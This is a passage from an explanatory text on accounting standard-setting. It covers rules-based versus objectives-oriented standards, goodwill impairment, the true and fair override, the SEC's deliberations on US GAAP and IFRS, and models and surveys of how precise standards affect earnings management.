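Their case against bright lines went beyond the lease percentages. Their main example was the old accounting for mergers, which allowed two methods. Under the purchase method, the buyer recorded the acquired company at the price it paid. Under pooling of interests, it carried over the acquired company's existing book values. A merger had to meet 12 criteria to qualify for pooling, almost all of them bright lines. A company that acquired 90 per cent of another by exchanging shares might qualify, while one that acquired 89 per cent could not.

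The staff illustrated the effect with a company bought for $1,000 whose books showed net assets of $400 and which earned $300 in the first year. Under pooling, the buyer reported the full $300. Under the purchase method, it recorded an extra $600 of assets and wrote them off over six years, so it reported $200. Cash flows were the same under both methods. Companies spent heavily to meet the pooling criteria, and the staff described the resulting comparability between companies as illusory. The FASB abolished pooling for new mergers in 2001.

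The staff also argued that detailed rules do not remove judgment. The FASB's derivatives standard listed nine exceptions to its scope, and an implementation group had dealt with 15 issues about those exceptions alone. Guidance on derivatives ran to more than 800 pages. An accountant still had to judge which exception fitted a contract, but that judgment had little to do with whether the accounts reflected the contract's economic effect.

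The staff called standards at the other extreme "principles-only", meaning that they set high-level requirements with little or no guidance on how to apply them. For some years, companies had to report a loss when long-lived assets such as factories were impaired, but no standard explained how to determine impairment. The staff expected such standards to lead to different accounting for similar events and more disputes after the fact.

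They recommended "objectives-oriented" standards instead. In announcing the study, the SEC (2003) listed five features. An objectives-oriented standard should:

- rest on an improved and consistently applied conceptual framework, the FASB's general account of what financial reporting is for;
- state its accounting objective clearly;
- give enough detail and structure for people to apply it consistently;
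- have as few exceptions as possible;
- avoid percentage tests that let companies comply technically while evading the standard's intent.

The staff claimed that standards of this kind, if properly constructed, might need less judgment than either extreme. They reasoned that a stated objective and some guidance leave fewer defensible answers than a bare principle, and that accountants no longer have to choose between conflicting exceptions.

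This is plausible for mergers, where removing the choice of method removed a whole class of disputes, but it is weaker as a general claim. The staff acknowledged that nobody could test their proposal directly before adopting it, and that its costs and benefits were extremely difficult to measure. One of their footnotes cites a 2002 study by Randall Rentfro and Karen Hooks, which found financial reporting less comparable when standards relied heavily on professional judgment. In another, they more modestly describe the judgment under objectives-oriented standards as in many respects "merely different" from the judgment under rules.

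The staff argued that objectives-oriented standards depend on rigorous enforcement, since dishonest managers would otherwise exploit the flexibility, and they rejected the idea that principles go with relaxed enforcement. To make the standards work, they were counting on stronger audit committees and the new PCAOB inspections as well as better drafting.

### Why goodwill is a problem for the proposal

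The study cited SFAS 142 as an example of a standard close to the ideal, partly because it set no maximum period for writing off intangible assets. Yet for the goodwill estimate above, either no loss or a loss of $76m could comply with SFAS 142.

Katherine Schipper, then a member of the FASB, used goodwill to show how many questions a principle leaves open. She asked at what level of the organisation and how often a company should test goodwill for impairment, how it should carry out the test when nobody can measure goodwill separately, and how it should work out the new figure if there is a loss. She then asked how many of these questions the standard itself should answer, and in how much detail (quoted in Benston, Bromwich and Wagenhofer, 2006, *Principles- Versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*).

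The level at which a business is tested can decide whether the company reports a loss. Suppose the business is worth $444m, as in the last row of the table, and belongs to a division with an older business recorded at $200m but worth $300m. Tested alone, the acquired business shows a loss of $76m. Tested as a division, the two are worth $744m against a recorded $720m, so there is no loss. A standard that fixes the level of testing would prevent the company from choosing the more convenient one, and an auditor could easily check compliance. It would not help anyone decide between growth of 2 and 3 per cent.

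Benston and his co-authors, three accounting professors, agreed with the SEC staff that bright lines do harm, and supported a move towards principles. But they described the five features as a wish list that every standard setter would endorse. One item on the list is "sufficient" detail, with no explanation of how much that is.

Benston and colleagues' main objection was that the form of a standard depends on what it measures. The SEC staff wanted standards to define and measure assets and liabilities first, and to derive profit from the changes in them. Benston and colleagues argued that in practice this leads to fair values, which are estimates of current market price. The price of an asset that trades often is easy to find and hard to dispute. For other assets the company has to use a model, and without detailed rules about the inputs, an auditor has no firm basis for challenging management.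 They therefore expected principles about fair value either to turn into rules or to produce numbers that auditors could not verify.

They preferred the traditional approach, which starts from revenues and expenses and ties most figures to actual transactions. It also needs estimates, but they argued that errors tend to correct themselves quickly as transactions are completed. The SEC staff had rejected this approach because they thought it became ad hoc and incoherent without a prior account of what a company owns and owes. The staff pointed to a series of industry-specific revenue standards that were inconsistent with one another.

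Goodwill shows what each side would give up. Writing off the $150m at $10m a year for 15 years would be simple to check, but the yearly charge would be the same whether the acquisition thrived or failed. An impairment test is meant to detect the failure, but it relies on forecasts by the managers who made the acquisition. Benston and colleagues thought that neither analysis nor data was likely to settle which accounting model was better.

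### The true and fair override

A standard can produce a misleading result even when companies apply it correctly. Some countries deal with this through a "true and fair override", which permits or requires a company to depart from an accounting standard if following it would misrepresent the company's position. British law has long had such an override. Under the Companies Act 1985, accounts had to give a true and fair view, and a company that departed from the detailed requirements to achieve this had to disclose the departure, the reasons for it and its effect. The Act did not define "true and fair", so the courts had the final decision. American professional rules contained a similar exception, but accountants almost never used it.

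The SEC staff decided against an override. They noted that reasonable people can disagree about the economics of a transaction, and thought the standard setter should settle the matter for everyone. They also thought that accounts meeting a well-drafted objective would almost certainly be true and fair already.

Benston and colleagues saw this as a serious mistake, especially for a system with many rules. The more detailed the guidance, the more likely it is to conflict with the principle behind it in some case that nobody foresaw. One of their examples is Enron, which bought an aeroplane lease and a security from the same seller and treated these unrelated assets as a "business" to get a favourable accounting treatment available only for acquisitions of businesses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, agreed because no rule at the time defined "business" in a way that excluded them. Benston and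 colleagues argued that, with an override in force, managers could not defend misleading accounts by pointing out that they had followed the rules.

Companies could use an override to escape standards they dislike. Gilad Livne and Maureen McNichols studied UK companies' use of overrides between 1998 and 2002. In their 2004 working paper, as Benston and colleagues report it, 73 per cent of the overrides were mechanical, meaning that the company was following an accounting standard that conflicted with an outdated part of the Companies Act. For instance, the Act required companies to depreciate all fixed assets, but the standard on investment properties did not allow them to depreciate those properties.

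About 19 per cent of the sample had used the strongest type, overriding an accounting standard itself. These companies performed worse economically than similar companies that used no override, and most overrides raised the performance they reported. Livne and McNichols thought this was consistent with opportunism. But a company in difficulty may also be more likely to have unusual circumstances that a standard fits badly. They also found that investors seemed to adjust for the effect in some cases, and that these companies' accounts were no less informative than those of the comparison group. Disclosure probably helps explain this, because a reader who knows the size of a departure can reverse it.

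UK enforcement left little room to abuse the true and fair override. The Financial Reporting Review Panel, which examined defective accounts, had published findings in 81 cases by the end of 2002. Companies used the override as a defence in roughly 20 to 30 per cent of these cases, and the panel accepted it once. In 1997 the IASB's predecessor added a much narrower override to the international standards. Companies could use it only if compliance would be so misleading that it defeated the purpose of the accounts and, from 2003, only where national regulation did not prohibit the departure.

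### Second-guessing and the growth of interpretations

Preparers and auditors often ask for rules, even when they dislike complexity, because many fear that a judgment made in good faith will look foolish or dishonest once the outcome is known. An article in CFO magazine describes the worry that principles will bring more "Monday-morning quarterbacking", or criticism with hindsight, from auditors, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers. A rule provides a defence, and the SEC staff agreed that showing compliance with GAAP gives managers and accountants some practical protection in litigation. One reaction in Accounting Today's *Profession Weighs in on SEC Endorsement of Principles-based Standards* (2003) was that with bright lines "you know where lines are".

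A rule also helps an auditor in arguments with a client. If the goodwill standard specified a maximum growth rate of 2 per cent, the auditor could cite it to refuse 3 per cent. Without that limit, the client can demand to see where the standard forbids 3 per cent, and can threaten to find a more accommodating auditor. The SEC staff warned that objectives-oriented standards would require companies to stop demanding written authority for every judgment, and would remove what the staff called a "security blanket" from auditors.

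People often justify demands for rules by appealing to comparability. At an SEC Historical Society panel discussion (2009), one speaker thought that people often used comparability as an excuse. The concern has some substance, as the range of possible goodwill losses shows, but people tend to raise it in favour of guidance that also protects them.

Interpretations then accumulate in a fairly predictable way. An industry group persuades the standard setter to grant an exception. Companies ask where the exception ends, and an official body draws a more precise boundary. Some companies arrange transactions to fall just inside it, which raises new questions. In 1984 the FASB's Emerging Issues Task Force, made up mainly of accountants from audit firms, began to answer such questions. By March 2003 it had taken up 434 issues, about 24 a year. The 1976 lease standard alone had about 25 amendments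 and official interpretations, and about 35 task force issues also concerned leases.

Fear of lawsuits is one reason US accounting standards are so long. Benston and colleagues count 2,240 pages of FASB standards up to September 2000, compared with 900 pages for all UK standards in force at the end of 1999. The comparison is rough, since US companies carried out more of the complex transactions that need long standards, and UK standards were also growing. Benston and colleagues also suggest that standard setters may write more standards than are needed because they have to show that they are active.

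The SEC staff wanted the task force to turn down more requests for guidance and to avoid bright lines in the answers it did give. They doubted that demand for guidance would fall as much as the supply, and expected accounting firms, professional bodies and trade groups to offer informal advice instead. Such advice can make a principle easier to apply, but it can also restore the thresholds that the standard setter removed. Benston and colleagues observed that accountants applying the looser international lease standard tended to consult the percentages in the American standard anyway.

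Another response was a proposed safe harbour, under which a company that had followed a proper procedure would not face regulatory or legal action merely because someone later disagreed with its conclusion. The SEC's acting chief accountant, Scott Taub, said the agency would at least consider the idea. An SEC advisory committee on financial reporting also considered how to treat professional judgment. The SEC published the committee's progress report for comment in February 2008, without adopting it as its own position (SEC 2008).

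According to another article in CFO, SEC insiders privately objected to safe harbours because they feared that the protected methods would become rules in practice. If a safe harbour covered companies that valued goodwill with a particular model and an outside appraiser, for example, most companies would use that model whether or not it suited their business. An auditor could then easily check that the company had followed the procedure, but the growth rate in the forecast would be as uncertain as before.

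## US GAAP, IFRS and the SEC's decision not to adopt IFRS

Accountants often call US GAAP rules-based and IFRS principles-based, but the SEC staff rejected both labels in their 2003 study. They considered many international standards rules-based, and others so general that they counted as principles-only. They also thought that many American standards came close to the objectives-oriented form they recommended, though those on leases, derivatives and share-based pay did not. The old lease standards do fit the usual labels, since the American one had percentages where the international one had phrases such as "major part".

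US GAAP and IFRS differ, for example, on research and development costs. ASC 730, the American standard, requires companies to report these costs as expenses when they incur them, with exceptions for some software. IAS 38, the international standard, treats research costs the same way but requires a company to record development costs as an asset once the project meets six conditions. Among other things, the company must show that the product is technically feasible, that it has the resources to finish it, and how the product will earn money.

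Suppose a carmaker spends $150m on a new engine, $70m of it after the project meets the IFRS conditions for recording an asset. Under US GAAP it reports an expense of $150m. Under IFRS it reports an expense of $80m and an asset of $70m, which it writes off over the years it sells the engine. If the managers decide that the engine proved feasible a few months earlier, when they had spent $15m less, the IFRS asset rises to $85m and the US GAAP figures stay the same. To check the US GAAP figures, an auditor mainly has to confirm that the money went on research and development. Under IFRS the auditor must also judge when the engine became feasible, and most of the evidence comes from the company's own engineers. The US GAAP rule is easier to check, but it keeps the development spending off the balance sheet even when the engine is very successful.

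IFRS has a sharper threshold than US GAAP for recording lawsuits and other uncertain losses. Both require a company to record a loss when it is "probable", but Orrell, Young and Zelic (2011) point out in *SEC Compares IFRSs With U.S. GAAP and Analyzes IFRSs in Practice* that they define the word and measure the loss differently. In IAS 37, "probable" means more likely than not, which is a bright line at 50 per cent. In ASC 450 it means "likely to occur", which many accountants take to be roughly 75 per cent. If every amount within a range is equally likely, IFRS requires the midpoint and US GAAP the lowest figure.

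Suppose a company would have to pay between $10m and $30m if it lost a case, and no figure in that range is more likely than another.

| Chance of losing | Loss under IFRS | Loss under US GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | None |
| 60% | $20m | None (disclosed in the notes) |
| 80% | $20m | $10m |

Staff of the IFRS Foundation (2012) later argued that both sets of standards are principle-based, because the boards draw most of their requirements from a conceptual framework, but accepted that US GAAP is more detailed and has more bright lines. This probably describes the two sets fairly overall, but it is a poor guide to any single standard.

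### From the Norwalk Agreement to the 2012 report

Such differences are expensive for a company that raises money in several countries, because it may have to prepare its accounts twice. In September 2002 the FASB and the IASB met in Norwalk, Connecticut, and agreed to make their existing standards compatible and to coordinate future work, a process that became known as convergence. The SEC staff supported convergence in 2003 and expected objectives-oriented standards to speed it up, since two boards can agree on a principle faster than on a detailed rule.

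At that time, a foreign company that filed accounts with the SEC under other standards had to add a reconciliation showing what its profit and equity would have been under US GAAP. In 2007 the SEC's commissioners voted unanimously to drop this requirement for foreign companies that used IFRS as issued by the IASB. The condition excluded local versions such as the EU's, which had left out part of the IASB's standard on financial instruments. According to the accounting firm Deloitte, the SEC gave some companies two years to switch to the IASB's version or go back to providing a reconciliation.

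The SEC also began to consider IFRS for American companies. Its proposed roadmap of November 2008 set milestones and planned a decision in 2011. If the milestones were met, US companies might have to use IFRS for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2014. Some could have started five years earlier.

In February 2010 the commissioners restated their support for a single set of global standards and described IFRS as the best candidate. They also directed the staff to carry out a work plan, which covered how well developed IFRS was, how consistently companies applied it, how independent the IASB was, how much investors knew about IFRS, how adopting it would affect other regulation and companies, and whether the accounting profession was ready.

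The staff published their 127-page final report on 13 July 2012. It contained no recommendation. A note in the SEC's *Work Plan for the Consideration of Incorporating International Financial Reporting Standards* (2012) explains that the commissioners had not approved the report and needed further analysis of whether a change would benefit US investors before making a decision. The date for a decision had already slipped from 2011 to 2012. In December 2011 the chief accountant, James Kroeker, had spoken of a delay of a "few months". He left the SEC in the month the report came out. A spokesperson then told the trade magazine The Accountant that the SEC had no timetable for a recommendation or a decision.

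That December, Minke-Girard (2012), a senior SEC accountant, repeated in *Remarks Before the 2012 AICPA Conference on Current SEC and PCAOB Developments* that the commissioners had made no policy decision on whether to adopt IFRS for US companies. They never voted on the question, so they never formally rejected IFRS, and the existing requirement to use US GAAP stayed in place.

### How consistently companies applied IFRS

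The staff's most detailed evidence on consistency is in the SEC's *An Analysis of IFRS in Practice* (2011). According to IAS Plus' *SEC releases reports on IFRS in practice and US GAAP-IFRS differences* (2011), the staff selected the companies in the 2009 Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's largest companies by revenue, that prepared IFRS accounts in English. There were 183, from 36 industries and 22 countries. About 80 per cent were from the EU, and Germany, France and the UK supplied more than half. Of the 183, 47 filed with the SEC, 29 had done so in the past and 107 did not.

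The staff found that the accounts "generally appeared to comply" with IFRS. However, some companies left out relevant accounting policies or described them too vaguely, and in certain cases this made the staff doubt whether the accounting complied. They also found that companies treated similar items differently:

- Half of the companies with joint ventures added their share of each venture's assets and debts to their own accounts, while the other half reported the investment as a single figure.
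- Most oil and gas companies treated exploration costs other than exploratory drilling as an expense, but most mining companies recorded all such costs as assets.
- Some companies wrote off globally known brands over a limited life, and others assumed that such brands would last indefinitely.
- Companies tested assets for impairment at different levels of the organisation.

The staff attributed these differences to options within IFRS, gaps in its guidance and non-compliance. IFRS then allowed both treatments of joint ventures, so any competent checker would have accepted either, even though the results were hard to compare. IFRS gave little guidance on exploration costs, so a checker did not have much to judge a company's policy against. Only non-compliance is a breach, and the staff could often do no more than suspect it, because they were reading published accounts without access to the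 companies' records.

The study also covered only very large companies, which could afford expert accountants and major audit firms. Smaller companies might have applied IFRS less consistently. The staff did not run the same test on US GAAP, and noted that they might have found similar problems there, so the study shows that IFRS accounts varied but not whether they varied more than American ones. Hans Hoogervorst, the IASB's chairman, objected to the staff's findings in a speech in Melbourne and wanted a clear answer from the SEC, whichever way it decided, according to Accounting Today's *IASB Wants 'Clarity' from SEC on IFRS Decision*.

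### One text under different enforcers

Many of the differences were between countries. Orrell and colleagues list examples from the staff's study. Some companies relied on guidance from their national standard setter for share-based pay, and others based their pension accounting on local guidance or adjusted it to fit. Many followed their country's regulations on how to lay out their accounts. When the IASB's interpretations committee settled a disputed point, some companies applied the decision late because their jurisdictions had adopted it late. All of these companies claimed to follow the same standards, but their auditors and regulators were working from somewhat different material.

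The SEC also enforces IFRS when it reviews the filings of foreign companies. In 2006 its staff examined the annual reports of more than 100 companies that had used IFRS for the first time. According to *Staff Observations in the Review of IFRS Financial Statements* (2007), they asked some companies for more information and others to change their presentation in future filings, and told a few to amend accounts they had already filed. In a later group of 140 foreign companies, nearly 70 per cent received comments on financial instruments and about half on the presentation of their accounts. A company listed only in Frankfurt or Paris would not have faced the SEC's questions, though its national regulator might have raised others.

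Enforcers may also carry over habits from the standards they know best. *SEC Staff Detail Frequent Comment Areas in Review of Filings by* (2011), a post on Jim Hamilton's blog, reports a speech in which Craig Olinger, an SEC deputy chief accountant, told accountants that the staff did not require companies to look to US GAAP when applying IFRS, but that companies could do so when appropriate. A company that looked to US GAAP might reach a different answer from one that consulted its French or German standard setter.

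Checkers in different countries can evidently reach different verdicts on the same text. The common understanding that makes a principle certain tends to develop within a country. Enforcement plausibly explains part of the variation, but the SEC study cannot show how much, because companies in different countries also had different industries, histories and national accounting traditions.

According to Journal of Accountancy's *SEC report offers detailed look at IFRS* (2012), judging whether auditors and regulators could hold companies to IFRS was among the most difficult parts of the SEC staff's work plan, and the staff had little direct insight into IFRS audits. Minke-Girard said that the PCAOB's inspections had so far revealed no auditing problems unique to IFRS. The staff also noted that recent objectives-based standards in US GAAP had not necessarily been difficult to audit or enforce.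 They concluded that IFRS needed to be applied more uniformly worldwide, but not that it was unenforceable in the United States.

### Control and cost

If the SEC had made the IASB's standards directly binding, a body outside the United States would have written the accounting standards for American companies. The vast majority of those the SEC staff consulted opposed this. Many American laws, regulations and private contracts also refer to US GAAP, and other regulators warned that losing some industry-specific standards would damage their work. According to the Journal of Accountancy, direct adoption might have needed new federal and state legislation.

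The staff described a middle option called endorsement. The FASB would examine each new international standard and bring it into US GAAP, usually without change. It could modify a standard to protect investors or the public interest, and fill gaps in rare cases. This would have kept an American body in charge and kept references to US GAAP in force. Robert Herz, a former FASB chairman, predicted that the SEC would choose it, but asked what would happen when the FASB rejected a standard.

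The IASB's funding was another concern. Its parent, the IFRS Foundation, could not require anyone to pay and depended partly on voluntary contributions from the large accounting firms, whose clients have to follow the standards.

Many companies told SEC staff that full adoption could be among the most expensive accounting changes they had ever made, and doubted that the benefits would justify the cost. The change would have affected about 10,000 companies. Large multinationals stood to gain from using one set of standards everywhere, but a company with no foreign business would have paid for new systems and training without that gain.

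Some companies would also have paid more tax under IFRS, which does not allow the "last in, first out" method of valuing inventory. US tax law lets a company use this method for tax only if it also uses it in its published accounts. Suppose a shop buys one item for $10 and an identical one for $15, then sells one for $20. Its profit is $5 under last in, first out, but $10 if it counts the older item as the one sold.

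### The IFRS Foundation's reply

The Foundation's staff published their answer in October 2012, although neither its trustees nor the IASB approved the paper. They agreed with much of the criticism. They wrote that the interpretations committee should be more active and that the benefits of IFRS depended on how well each country enforced it. They saw the IASB's part in enforcement as writing clear standards that translate easily. They added that adoption would not weaken American enforcement, because the SEC would remain the only enforcer in the United States.

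The Foundation's staff disputed the SEC staff's count of fewer than 30 contributing countries. They counted 69 by including each EU member state and the countries that paid royalties. They also pointed out that a US contribution in proportion to the size of the American economy would have been just over £4m, but the Foundation expected only £1.3m in 2012, while Americans held between 20 and 25 per cent of the seats on its various bodies. The SEC staff's concern about independence was therefore partly a result of the low US contribution.

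The Foundation did not object to endorsement, which most countries using IFRS already practised in some form, but it warned that other countries would take American changes to the standards as permission to make their own. It doubted that the United States could bring in IFRS one standard at a time, because the standards refer to one another so often, and it found no country that had succeeded that way.

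More than 100 countries had already adopted IFRS, and the Foundation argued that after ten years of convergence the United States had less to change than other major economies had. This is good evidence that adoption was feasible but weaker evidence that it was worthwhile, because investors around the world already knew US GAAP, and many of the other countries had probably gained more by replacing standards that few foreigners understood.

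### Where the boards agreed and where they split

The most successful joint project was on revenue. The FASB wanted to replace its inconsistent industry standards, and the IASB had little guidance on complicated sales. In May 2014 the two boards issued nearly identical standards, ASC 606 and IFRS 15. A company identifies the contract and each separate promise in it, works out the total price, divides the price among the promises, and records revenue as it fulfils each one.

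Suppose a phone company charges $1,200 for a handset and 24 months of service, which would cost $600 and $900 if sold separately. Under both US GAAP and IFRS, it divides the $1,200 in the same proportions, so it records $480 of revenue when it hands over the phone and $30 for each month of service.

A company can apply the model only if it is probable that the customer will pay, but "probable" still means different things in IFRS and US GAAP because the boards kept its existing meaning in each. If a customer is 60 per cent likely to pay, the contract passes this test under IFRS but probably not under US GAAP.

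The boards agreed about how to treat leases on the balance sheet but disagreed about how lessees should report the expense. The IASB regarded every lease as a form of borrowing. The FASB thought renting an office was different from buying one on credit, and many American companies wanted to keep reporting rent as an even yearly cost.

The boards also failed to agree on how banks should account for loan losses. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks generally recorded a loss on a loan only after something had gone wrong, which critics said was too late. Both boards decided that banks should record expected losses earlier. In 2011 they proposed a joint model that sorted loans into groups by how far their credit quality had worsened. American respondents objected that the model would be hard to understand, apply and audit, and in 2012 the FASB began to develop its own.

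Under the FASB's standard, issued in 2016, a bank records the losses it expects over the whole life of a loan as soon as it makes the loan. Under the IASB's IFRS 9, issued in 2014, the bank first records the losses it expects from defaults in the next 12 months, and moves to lifetime losses if the risk of default rises significantly. If a bank lends $100m for five years and expects to lose $500,000 from defaults in the first year and $3m in total, it initially records $3m under US GAAP and $500,000 under IFRS.

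The FASB's approach avoids arguments about when risk has risen "significantly", but it requires banks to forecast losses over the loan's entire life from the first day. The IASB thought that recording all expected losses at once would understate the value of a new loan, because the interest rate already compensates the bank for expected defaults. The IASB's standard also sets a numerical threshold, under which a bank must presume that risk has risen significantly once a payment is more than 30 days late, unless it can show otherwise.

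In November 2011, SEC staff doubted that the boards would converge on financial instruments. In its 2012 reply, the IFRS Foundation warned that the two sets of standards might diverge again if the United States did not decide on adoption. They did diverge on loans.

### Foreign companies' accounts in 2025 and 2026

IFRS has not returned as a serious proposal for US companies. The recent debate concerns foreign companies that file IFRS accounts in the United States. In June 2025 the SEC asked for views on which companies should count as foreign private issuers, its term for foreign companies that qualify for lighter requirements. One possibility was to require a minimum amount of trading outside the United States or a listing on a major foreign exchange. Linklaters' *SEC Could Reconsider Whether Non-U.S. IFRS Issuers Must Reconcile to U.S. GAAP* explains that a company that lost this status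 would also lose the right to file IFRS accounts without a reconciliation to US GAAP. The SEC could therefore reduce the number of IFRS filers without changing any accounting requirement.

In a speech in Paris on 10 September 2025, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, warned that the SEC might have to review its 2007 decision, which he had voted for as a commissioner. Thomson Reuters' *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies' Use of Global Accounting Standards in US* reports him saying that if the IASB did not receive full and stable funding, one reason for the decision might no longer hold. He was concerned that the IFRS Foundation, which now also has to fund a board for sustainability standards, would neglect the IASB. He also said that the SEC did not intend to discourage foreign companies from listing in the United States.

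He objected to the IASB's funding, not to the quality of its standards or how consistently companies apply them. The SEC staff had raised the same concern in 2012. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies' Accounting Flexibility* reports that the Foundation relies on voluntary contributions, while the FASB receives fees that federal law requires listed companies to pay. It adds that Congress had threatened the FASB's budget over new tax disclosures, so even a legal right to funding does not remove political pressure.

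In May 2026 the SEC proposed several changes to company reporting. Mondaq's *SEC Delivers On Promise Of Reforms* reports that these applied to domestic companies and that the SEC left changes for foreign issuers until later. The SEC's 2026 agenda listed October as the expected date for a proposal on who qualifies as a foreign private issuer. The proposal was still only an agenda item in late September, according to Mondaq's *Recent SEC Updates Affecting Foreign Private Issuers*, and foreign companies using the IASB's version of IFRS could still file without a reconciliation.

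## Whether precise accounting standards reduce earnings management

In debates over US GAAP and IFRS, supporters of detailed standards often argue that managers will manipulate profit less when the standards leave them less to decide. Critics argue that precise rules let managers see exactly what they need to work around. Researchers have tested both claims since the 1990s, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they have measured different things as earnings management.

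*Earnings Management, Conservatism, and Earnings Quality* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2011) distinguishes accounting earnings management from real earnings management. Accounting earnings management influences how the accounts present transactions that have already happened. Real earnings management changes the transactions themselves, and Ewert and Wagenhofer include deals that managers structure for their accounting effect. This section covers structuring separately because precise rules affect it differently from how they affect spending cuts.

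### Three ways to find $3m

Suppose an invented manufacturer has promised investors a profit of $50m and is heading for $47m.

The finance director can change an estimate. The company sold 100,000 machines under guarantee this year and expects to repair 5 per cent of them at $1,000 each, so it has to record a cost of $5m. If the director assumes 2 per cent, the cost falls to $2m and the company reaches its target. If 5 per cent of the machines do break, the company has to record the other $3m later. Accountants call entries like this one accruals. They record income or costs in a different period from the cash, and a bias in them usually reverses.

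The director can also structure a transaction to avoid reporting an expense. Until the mid-2000s, US GAAP generally let a company report no expense for ordinary share options if the exercise price was at least the market price on the day of the award. A company that had planned to offer a discount worth $3m could instead grant more options at the market price, giving staff similar value, and report no expense without making a false estimate.

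Finally, the company can cancel $3m of research. Its profit rises by $3m at once, because US GAAP treats research as an immediate expense. The accounts are accurate, but the company is harmed years later, when a competitor has the better machine. Such cuts seem to be common. In a survey cited by HKUST (2013), 80 per cent of chief financial officers pointed to cuts in research, advertising and maintenance as a way to deliver earnings.

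An auditor can challenge the repair estimate by looking at past repairs. The auditor can also check that the options' exercise price matches the market price, but if it does, there is little ground for objecting. The cut in research spending gives the auditor nothing to correct. Ewert and Wagenhofer note more generally that accounting standards often cannot prevent real earnings management, because they cannot distinguish normal transactions from those that managers carry out only to change reported profit.

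A rule could stop managers from biasing an estimate if it forbade them to make it. If the standard did not allow the manufacturer to record future repairs, the director could not understate them, but the company would report a profit of $52m and investors would have no warning of the repair costs. For this reason, Ewert and Wagenhofer argue that a standard that leaves some room for manipulation can be better than one that leaves none.

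### The Ewert and Wagenhofer model

In *Economic Effects of Tightening Accounting Standards to Restrict Earnings Management* (2005), Ewert and Wagenhofer modelled what managers do when standards make it harder to bias the accounts. The simplest model of this kind appears in *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University.

In the simple version, a manager knows the company's true value *v* and reports *r* = *v* + *b*, where *b* is a bias. The bias costs the manager ½*cb*², which covers things like arguing with the auditor and the risk of being caught. A tighter standard means a higher *c*. Investors cannot see *v*, but they know that managers exaggerate, so they subtract the bias they expect, and a manager who reported honestly would be undervalued. The manager adds bias until one more dollar of it costs as much as it gains, which gives *b* = 1/*c*. Investors can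 work this out too, so they recover *v* exactly, and the manager bears a cost of 1/(2*c*) without misleading anyone. Doubling *c* halves both the bias and this wasted cost, so tighter standards are purely beneficial in this version.

Ewert and Wagenhofer's model adds two features. Investors do not know how much a particular manager cares about the share price, so they cannot subtract the exact bias. The manager can also raise profit by changing real business decisions, at the company's expense. The equations below simplify the model but keep both features, and they use different notation.

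The manager reports *r* = *v* + *a* + *d*, where *a* is accounting bias and *d* is the profit gained by real means, such as cutting research. These cost ½*ca*² and ½*kd*². Investors raise the share price by *β* for each extra dollar of reported profit. The manager's concern for the share price, *z*, averages 1 but varies, perhaps with how many shares the manager hopes to sell after the results. The manager chooses *d* during the year, before *z* is known, and *a* after the year has ended. The best choices are:

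- accounting bias: *a* = *zβ* ÷ *c*
- real earnings management: *d* = *β* ÷ *k*

Investors can predict *d* and allow for it, but *a* varies with *z*, which they cannot see. They respond to the report only as far as it reflects *v*, so with normally distributed values:

*β* = var(*v*) ÷ (var(*v*) + *β*² var(*z*) ÷ *c*²)

A tighter standard raises *c*, which reduces the accounting bias and makes it vary less from manager to manager. The report becomes a better guide to the company's value, so investors react more strongly to it and *β* rises. An extra dollar of profit is then worth more to the manager, but the cost of cutting research stays the same because the accounting standard does not affect *k*. The manager therefore cuts more research.

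The table shows the effect when both variances are 1, *k* is 2 and the unit of money is $10m.

| Cost of accounting bias (*c*) | Price response (*β*) | Average accounting bias | Real earnings management | Value lost through real cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | $6.8m | $3.4m | $1.2m |
| 2 | 0.85 | $4.2m | $4.2m | $1.8m |
| 4 | 0.95 | $2.4m | $4.7m | $2.2m |

As the standard tightens, total earnings management falls from $10.2m to $7.1m, but the value lost through real cuts nearly doubles. *Modeling the Effect of Tightening Accounting Standards on Earnings Management* (2010) reworks the 2005 model under different assumptions and also finds more real earnings management but less accounting and overall earnings management. Ewert and Wagenhofer were more cautious about the overall effect, and warned in their later review that standards that reduce discretion may make society worse off.

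*Analytical research in accounting* (Wagenhofer, 2023) gives two possible reasons for the shift besides the price response. The usual one is that managers have a target to reach and use whichever method costs less. The other, which Wagenhofer credits to the accounting theorist Joel Demski, is that more rules-based standards restrict accounting choices but encourage managers to structure transactions. Wagenhofer's test of his own explanation, the price response, is whether reported profits become more informative to investors after a standard tightens, even though managers cut more real spending.

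A newer model gets the same result without any share price. In Krapp, Schultze and Weiler's *Real versus accounting earnings management* (2024), a manager receives a share of each year's profit for two years, and an investment made in the first year pays off only in the second. The manager can record part of the payoff a year early, at a personal cost that rises with *λ*, the tightness of the rules. The amount invested is

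*I* = *λδs*₂*θ* ÷ (*λ* − (*s*₁ − *δs*₂)²)

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the manager's shares of profit in the two years, *θ* is the return on the investment and *δ* is how much the manager values the second year relative to the first. With invented values of 0.8, 0.5, 1 and 0.6, the manager invests 0.40 when *λ* is 1, 0.34 when it is 2, and close to 0.30 when the rules are so tight that early recording is impossible. This holds the profit shares fixed, whereas shareholders in the full model adjust them. Here discretion over the accounts does some good, because it lets a manager with a short horizon get credit for an investment sooner.

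In both models, "tight" describes how hard it is for a manager to bias the accounts, which is not quite the same as how precisely a standard is worded. A maximum growth rate in a goodwill standard would make bias harder, but so would an auditor who is willing to refuse an optimistic forecast. Precise wording may also make structuring easier, because a deal's designers can see what terms they need. Neither model represents that effect separately.

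### What auditors saw their clients do

The most direct evidence on structuring comes from auditors who had watched managers try it. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, surveyed 253 auditors at one of the Big 5, then the five largest accounting firms. The auditors described 515 occasions when they believed a client had tried to manage earnings, and said whether they had required the client to adjust the accounts.

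Nelson and colleagues found that managers were more likely to attempt earnings management with structured transactions when the standard was precise, and with unstructured ones when it was imprecise. Auditors were less likely to require an adjustment for these attempts. A client who had structured a lease to come out at 89 per cent could show that it met the test, while a client with an optimistic repair estimate could rely on the standard's vagueness. Auditors were more likely to require an adjustment when an attempt raised current profit, when they considered it material, and when the client was small. Attempts to lower current profit were more common with unstructured transactions or imprecise standards, which makes sense because a manager can set aside too much for future costs in a good year and release the excess in a bad one.

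*How Are Earnings Managed?* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2003) sorts the same 515 attempts by their main approach, such as recognising expenses or revenue.

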